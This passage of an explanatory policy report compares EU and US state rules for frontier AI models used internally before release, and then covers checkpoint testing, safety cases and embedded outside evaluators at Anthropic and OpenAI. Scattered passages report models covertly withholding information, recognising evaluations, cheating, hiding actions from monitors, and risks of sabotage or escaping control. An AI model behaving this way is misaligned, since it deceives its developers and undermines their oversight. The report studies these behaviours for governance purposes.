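Existing American guidelines are poorly suited to these early steps. They exempt synthetic DNA that cannot replicate in any living cell, unless it is designed to alter a genome permanently or produces a potent toxin. Mirror DNA seems to qualify for this exemption, because no existing cell can copy it. A biosafety committee might therefore never review the work that leads up to a mirror cell.

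The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended in March 2026 that countries agree on safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The US policy issued that July lists creating mirror organisms as one way of making a biological agent more harmful, so the ban on federal funding covers it. The ban would not stop a private backer with enough money from attempting it.

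## What must AI developers do before release?

AI developers don't need anyone's approval to train a frontier model or let their staff use it, whereas an American virologist may need a committee's approval before starting an experiment. The laws that apply to AI developers before release mostly require them to write and follow safety plans and send reports to officials. Some of these duties cover internal use, but the wording is often vague, and officials have few ways to check what companies tell them.

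Of the four main laws, only the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and part of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and the most demanding Illinois rules start a year later. The US has no equivalent federal statute, although several bills are pending. A federal order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and company rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

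### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The strictest rules apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

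The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory writes a framework describing how it assesses and controls risks, and decides for itself how to divide risks into levels and which risks are acceptable. When it places a model on the market, it also gives the Commission's AI Office a more detailed Model Report, with test results and a description of the model's abilities.

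Placing a model on the market triggers these duties, but they also apply to earlier work on the model. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) points out that signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and may continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. A developer that plans to release a model therefore can't leave its risk assessment until the end, although the AI Office may not see the results until release.

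### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws have similar terms. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

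California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify dangerous abilities, secure unreleased model weights and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. This is management-based regulation, because each company chooses its own safeguards and the state can penalise it for ignoring them.

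Every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the developer may set another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. At or before release, the developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

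Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, which aligned the law with California's. The original covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopted California's definition.

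New York goes further than California in one respect. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, prohibits a large developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its owners, its offices and its contacts. It must list the company's models only if the responsible office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, asks. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules requiring further reports, so the law may eventually require much more than it does now.

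Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must have access to unredacted versions of its published documents, although the company may forbid copying or make the auditor read them on its premises. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, but doesn't have to test the models or judge the quality of the company's framework.

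| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁵ FLOP for the heaviest duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developer must register | No state-style register | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
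| Reports on internal use | In the Model Report | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |

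A first violation of any of the three state laws can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. In New York and Illinois, each later violation can cost up to $3 million.

Earlier drafts of the California and New York bills were stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Legislators also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries that companies send to the state. According to CSIS, California added a requirement in July 2025 that developers use outside evaluators and then dropped it, and New York removed a similar requirement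 after fierce opposition.

The California changes suggest that bargaining, as well as the product-law assumptions that Kwon and Casper blame, weakened the coverage of internal use. Legislators had considered telling the public more about internal risks and decided against it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the resulting template as the basis for a national standard.

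### What counts as extensive internal use?

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps. It is often unclear which internal uses the rules cover, companies assess risks at fixed times although their systems keep changing, and regulators can't see the systems for themselves. Illinois passed its law later but copied much of the wording Kwon and Casper criticised.

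The scope of all three state laws is least clear where they cover internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", but none of the laws defines "extensively". It could depend on how long staff have used the model, how many tasks they give it, how many other systems it can reach, or how far the company relies on its work. A company could give a model to 200 researchers for six weeks and call this a trial rather than extensive use.

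The vague word "extensively" affects when a company has to stop and review its safeguards, but it doesn't let the company exclude light internal use from the law altogether. The framework must separately cover catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", with no mention of how extensive that use is, and the three-monthly summaries also concern internal use in general.

Kwon and Casper suggest two clearer ways to decide when a rule applies. A rule could apply once a system does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive equipment, or runs with fewer safeguards than usual. This follows the risk closely, but regulators would depend on the company to report when a system meets one of these conditions. Alternatively, a rule could apply once the company has spent a set amount of computation on running the model. This would be easier to verify and harder to evade,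 but it could miss dangerous uses that need little computation and cover harmless ones that need a lot.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The EU's AI Act may not apply to purely internal use. This matters for models that companies never release, and also for the months in which staff use a model before its release.

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or that put AI systems into service there. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that an AI company does this when it gives its own staff a coding system, because the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether the users are customers or employees.

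Article 2(1) also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. A Californian company might therefore come under the Act by letting engineers in Dublin use an internal system, or even by sending them research that the system produced in San Francisco. It could try to avoid the Act by keeping both the system and its output away from its European offices.

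It is harder to tell whether the Act covers internal models than whether it covers internal systems. A model is its weights, while a system also includes the software and permissions that let the model take actions such as editing the company's code. The duties on systemic risk apply to models, but Article 2(1) mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. Someone could conclude that a company may use a model internally indefinitely without owing those duties.

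Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that the Act can cover models a company uses only internally. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo thinks this would bring most internally used frontier models under the Act, since staff can do little with a model that isn't built into a system. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

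He is less convinced by a broader argument that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines do include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples. But this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and most people wouldn't understand "market" that way.

Recital 97 also contains the best argument against coverage. The duties on models should not apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could say that this describes its AI research assistant. A regulator could reply that if a company's product is AI models, work on the next one is essential. A later sentence in the recital states that models with systemic risk should always be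 subject to the relevant obligations. That favours coverage, but recitals only help interpret the Act's articles and can't override them. Article 3(63), which is legally binding, defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Companies might also rely on either of two research exemptions. One, in Article 2(8), covers "research, testing or development activity" before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when staff start using the system for real work, because the company has then put it into service. The distinction is easy to apply if a company finishes a system and then hands it over, but harder if the same staff use and retrain it every week.

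Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because "sole" rules out systems with several purposes and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He distinguishes the two kinds of research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, work is scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas improving a production process is product research. By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour safely would be scientific research, while a system that finds more efficient ways to train the company's next model would be product research.

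Pistillo acknowledges problems with this analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, so a limit on scale may exclude real science. EU data-protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, which would help an AI company claim the exemption. A purely scientific result may also later be useful in a product.

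Pistillo concludes that the articles can be read consistently. On his reading, the Act covers internal deployment, except for purely scientific systems, and does not cover research and development before deployment. But he calls its application to internal systems "an open question", which seems right because his case depends heavily on a recital and on definitions borrowed from other laws. Kwon and Casper are more confident that the Act covers most internal use, but they rely on an earlier paper of his, so their agreement adds little independent support.

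### Assessing a model that keeps changing

Even if a law clearly covers an internal model, an assessment of that model may soon be out of date. The EU's Code comes closest to dealing with this. A signatory must update its Model Report when the model's abilities change materially, for example because the company gave it more tools or more computation for each task. It must also reassess the model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have "materially undermined" its case that the model is safe. Kwon and Casper object that the company itself decides whether a change is material, and could decide that each small change is immaterial.

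The state laws leave the same decision to the company, which must explain in its framework how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". In the New York and Illinois texts, those disclosures are the transparency reports due at release, so even a drastic change to an unreleased model doesn't require a new report. Officials might not learn of the change until the next quarterly summary, if then.

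A company's own definition of a significant change can determine whether it ever reassesses a model. Suppose staff retrain a model every week, each version scores 2% higher than the last on a test of dangerous abilities, and company policy requires a reassessment after a 10% improvement. If the company compares each version with the one before, it will never reassess the model, even though the score will be 67% higher after 26 weeks (1.02²⁶ ≈ 1.67). Comparing each version with the last one assessed would require a reassessment after five weeks (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10). None of the state laws specifies which comparison to use. A regulator could fix this particular problem with one sentence, though real abilities rarely improve so smoothly and tests measure them imperfectly.

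### What can regulators see?

American officials learn about internal use mainly through the three-monthly summaries. The laws require only a summary of any assessment the company has made, so officials don't receive the test results, the methods or the records of what went wrong. Kwon and Casper found no independent way in the California or New York laws to check the summaries' accuracy. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would struggle to identify one without the underlying evidence.

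All three states keep the reports from the public, which makes sense because thieves and rivals could exploit leaked information. But that risk doesn't justify giving regulators so little. Kwon and Casper propose sending regulators the underlying test data, under protections like those already used in banking, nuclear power and medicine.

They argue that in the EU, the AI Office would mainly receive the company's general framework if a model stayed internal, because companies owe Model Reports only when they place a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their own reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe a Model Report then too. The dispute over the recital therefore affects both which models the Act covers and what officials see.

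Employees may know things that the official reports leave out. California and Illinois protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices a problem would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. New York's RAISE Act has no such protections.

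The public will learn even less. New York's office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report from January 2028 with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, and Illinois must send its governor and legislature a similar one from January 2029. Neither law requires officials to publish these reports. They will mainly cover incidents and may show little about how companies use their models when nothing has gone wrong.

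### One model, from January to August 2027

Suppose a large Californian company has offices in New York, Chicago and Dublin and has signed the EU's Code. It finishes training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027, and staff in all its offices start using the model in February. They alter it every week. In May someone steals a copy of the weights, and in August the company releases the model worldwide.

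In January the company must have a published framework under the California and New York laws, and a disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois. None of these documents has to mention the new model. Article 52 of the EU's Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk. But the company could argue that the exclusion in Article 3(63) means a model still in development isn't yet a general-purpose model. If it stayed silent on that basis, no authority would know that the model existed.

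When staff begin using the model in February, the company's framework must already explain how it reviews risks before extensive internal use. The company decides whether this use is extensive, and it doesn't have to tell any state that the use has begun. Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. If Pistillo's reading of the EU Act is correct, the company has put a system into service in Dublin and placed the model on the market, so it would have to send the AI Office a Model Report in February. On the narrower reading, it could wait until August.

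The company sends its first summary to the three states at the end of March and another at the end of June. By then staff have altered the model about 20 times. If the company assessed the risk from internal use just once, in February, its summaries may describe a version that nobody uses any more. No state would learn what the changes were, which tools staff had connected to the model, or whether they had made several versions of it. The Code would require a reassessment if the changes were material, but the company would decide whether they were.

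On 10 May the company discovers the theft. Nobody has been hurt, so it doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in New York or Illinois, where stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. California narrowed its law in a similar way. If the thief later used the model to injure someone, the company would have 72 hours from learning of it to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California. The EU's Code is stricter, because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. The AI Office should therefore hear about the theft in May, if the Act covers the model by then. If it doesn't, none of these laws would require the company to tell any authority, although other laws on data breaches or investor disclosures might apply.

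Under the state rules, a company would have to report a model that deceived it, for example by hiding its actions from monitoring software to finish a task, even if nobody was hurt. This applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not have been reportable under these rules, since nobody was injured and OpenAI found no sign that its models were pursuing anything beyond the test answers.

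In August the company publishes a transparency report, which it may do on the day of release. The report covers the model's intended uses and summarises the company's risk assessments, but it doesn't have to mention the theft or list the weekly changes. On either reading of the Act, the company must now send the AI Office a Model Report, which has to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. On the narrower reading, European officials would learn about six months of internal research only after it had happened. If the company had cancelled the release, they might never have received the Model Report.

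If the same events happened in 2028, the Illinois auditor could also examine how the company had applied its framework to internal use. But the audit is annual, so the auditor might not arrive until months after the theft.

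## How can risk be assessed during development?

The laws on frontier AI mostly let developers decide, in their own safety frameworks, when to assess a model and what to test for. Under a thorough procedure, the developer would forecast a model's abilities before training and agree in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. It would test the model at set points during training and decide each time whether to continue. It would assess the model again before staff use it for real work, and after any material change to it.

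### Before training starts

A developer can forecast a large model's performance by training much smaller ones and extending the trend in their results. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. This method predicts general measures, such as how often a model errs in predicting text, better than specific abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. It also does not account for whatever the developer adds later through post-training and tools.

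Expert judgement can also be wrong, even when specialists forecast only a few months ahead in their own field. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR later estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic, although the figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

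The developer then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. For example, it might promise that if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, it will protect the model's weights against well-funded thieves before training continues. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises "if-then commitments" and argues that companies should adopt and publish them while they are still rough, then revise them often. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core. AI developers had no comparable statistics, and Karnofsky thought a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop.

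Agreeing on thresholds early helps, because a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to find its test results acceptable. But vaguely worded thresholds can still be disputed later. Pistillo quotes thresholds for AI research that refer to "dramatic acceleration" in progress, or to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard such wording is to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. According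 to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied to METR's findings that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If careful readers of the same policy can't agree whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has a lot of freedom to decide that it hasn't.

### Checkpoints during training

A checkpoint evaluation is a test of a partly trained or newly changed model at a point fixed in advance. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might test the model at 10²⁵ FLOP, each time the total doubles, and at the end. That gives five checkpoints:

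10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵, 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Testing a model each time its training computation doubles makes sense because models tend to improve by roughly similar amounts with each doubling. But the tests are unevenly spaced in time. If the run lasts 100 days at a constant speed, the tests fall on days 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100, with 40 days of training between the third and fourth. A developer could also require a test at least every two weeks.

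Companies have spaced their tests more widely. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in efficiency, or after six months of further training and refinement. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Either multiple would give the 100-day run only three tests, including those at the start and finish. The time limits matter too, because post-training can add a lot of ability with comparatively little computation.

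At each checkpoint, the developer gets scores and transcripts from tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. In a 2024 exercise described in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, an Anthropic researcher launched a thousand copies of a program and told them to steal data from simulated targets. Such tests can underestimate an unfinished model, which may be capable of a task but follow instructions too poorly to show it. Testers can reduce this problem by giving a copy of the model some extra training before testing it.

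The opposite problem arises when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, trained the model o3 to stop withholding or distorting information that mattered to its tasks, and its rate of this covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that the results might be partly due to models getting better at recognising evaluations. Cotra (2026) similarly notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from the alignment scores companies publish whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests.

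Evaluators can check for some of these problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to fill in an "assurance checklist" and used AI to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although the review found many cases of cheating. These checks work only if the company answers honestly and the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

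### Continuing, pausing and putting the model to work

After each checkpoint, the company can continue training, add safeguards before continuing, or pause. It should consider what the model might be able to do by the next test as well as its latest score, because the model will keep learning in between. A model that falls just short of a threshold on day 40 may be well past it by day 80. The company therefore needs a safety margin, and a larger one when tests are further apart.

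The evidence at this step includes test results and the state of the company's safeguards, but commercial pressure can affect how managers interpret both. "If there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning," Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Mint. Still, companies do sometimes slow down. Cotra notes that after the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

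Staff may start using a model before its training ends, so the assessment before internal deployment can't always wait for the finished version. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use late in its training, and more staff used the model over time, according to a company document that Pistillo quotes. Assessors need to check the model's permissions as well as its abilities, and find out who would notice if it misbehaved.

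A trial with a few staff provides some of this evidence, but people who know they are in a trial may supervise the model more closely than busy colleagues will later. Finding no problems is also weak evidence if the monitoring is poor.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered a month from 16 February 2026, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This suggests that outsiders can assess unreleased models without publishing many secrets, although a month's assessment goes out of date quickly.

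### When small changes add up

The last step is to reassess the model after a material change. The main evidence is a comparison of test scores and, as in the earlier example of weekly retraining, the result can depend on which older version staff choose. Suppose ten successive updates each raise a score by 4%, and company policy requires a reassessment after a gain of 5%. If staff compare each version only with the one before, they will never reassess the model, although the total gain is about 48%:

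1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48

The trigger therefore has to be based on cumulative change since the last assessment. The company would then reassess the model after every second update, when the score is about 8% higher.

Counting gains cumulatively also makes them easier to distinguish from random variation. If the same model's score can vary by 3% from one test run to the next, staff may reasonably dismiss a 4% gain as chance, but not a cumulative gain of 48%.

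A trigger based on test scores misses some changes in risk. If a company gives a model access to its payment system, the model can do more damage, but its score stays the same. A test also stops measuring gains once a model gets nearly everything right. The developer therefore needs separate triggers for new tools, wider permissions and weaker supervision, and needs to introduce harder tests from time to time.

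### What the companies have promised

The frameworks of the four largest American developers cover parts of this procedure. They differ in when they require an assessment, but all leave the decision to people in the company.

| Company and version | When it assesses a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | In recurring risk reports, with an update when it releases a much more capable model | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
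| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before release, and before internal use of agents that are a large advance on earlier ones | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Through regular tests for early warning signs, before release, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Internal governance bodies |
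| Meta, February 2025 | During development and before release | Senior leaders |

OpenAI sets two thresholds for its models. If a model reaches the lower one, "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches the upper one, "Critical", OpenAI must also have them during development. Meta's 2025 framework committed the company to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. Pistillo notes that Meta's new framework, published in 2026, defines internal deployment as covering models available only to Meta's staff.

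OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 that the committee could halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. This power makes the committee a stronger check than an advisory group, though it is still part of the organisation.

Anthropic used to make the firmest promise. In October 2024, it reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", in an announcement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), issued in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy*, the new version added recurring risk reports, review by outside experts, and a public plan for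 improving safety.

Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, since one company's pause doesn't stop its rivals from building the same thing. But the old promise was also meant to give Anthropic a reason to finish its safeguards on time. Under the new policy, a worrying assessment leads to a report and a decision by managers, who may still pause but haven't promised to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. This fits the company's view that pausing works better collectively, but it makes a pause depend on competitors agreeing.

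### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Besides reporting test results, the developer has to explain why they justify its conclusion and what would make that conclusion wrong.

A developer might claim that 500 engineers can use a new model to write code for three months without a serious risk of catastrophe. It could argue that the model isn't capable of causing one, that monitoring and restricted permissions would stop the model, or that the model has no tendency to try. Incapability is usually the easiest to show, but this gets harder as models improve, so the developer has to rely more on its safeguards and on the model's behaviour. The argument covers only the stated use, so the developer needs a new one if it gives the model internet access or keeps using it for a year.

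Apollo Research is checking a set of claims of this kind at OpenAI. According to the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the claims are that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Listing the claims separately lets a reviewer challenge each one and shows that they are less independent than they look. If a model could hide its reasoning, the company might have missed earlier attempts, which would weaken the claim about internal use as well as the one about detection.

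Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases. According to METR, the evidence for a 2025 pilot report on sabotage included tests of specific dangers, audits of the model's alignment, trials on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and the behaviour of models already in use. METR also interviewed key employees. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

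In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used weak evidence from a staff survey. METR then reviewed the section again, taking account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and five passages missing from the public version. A reader with only the published report could not have done the same review. Because Anthropic had written its argument down, METR could reject the reasoning without having to show that the model was dangerous.

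However, a well-organised safety case can still be wrong, and its organisation could make the evidence look stronger than it is. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for outsiders to verify.

### METR's place at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun working this way. The company said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

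METR's six-member team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

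Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the team's work. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

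METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a separate project that had begun earlier. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it and removed most of the key evidence, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The terms announced in October seem better because they limit redactions to narrow categories. How much better they are will depend on whether Anthropic decides that those categories cover details of its research methods.

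Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. NDTV describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. Their access is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

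| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower assessment than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
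| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four tasks concern models during development, where outside evidence is scarcest. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. METR can set its own priorities within one training run and test versions of the model saved at different points in it. This is close to a checkpoint evaluation by an outsider, though OpenAI selected the run.

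Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms of an embedded assessment. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks for the pilot, starting in early December. OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace, and Transluce takes no other payment. OpenAI approves the staff involved and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information.

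The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit because the public has few other ways to learn about those models. The Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act, will receive the complete findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics objected most strongly to the restrictions on talking to staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that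 embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would prevent Apollo from repeating an unfounded rumour as fact. But employees may withhold information if they know the company will review what they say. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

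Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more useful for holding a company to its framework because METR can report on company practices.

Even with full access, an evaluator who has little time may miss the most important evidence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had too much material to analyse themselves and gave much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

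### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its safety agreements with four firms as part of keeping that promise, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

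Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. If both deadlines hold, companies will choose their auditors before the standards are final, and some may choose a firm that turns out to lack the right expertise.

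The accord could extend outside checking beyond the two companies that have embedded assessors. But auditors may do quite different work from assessors such as METR, which can examine whether a company's tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. An auditor can confirm that the company ran those tests on the dates it promised.

### Who chooses the tests?

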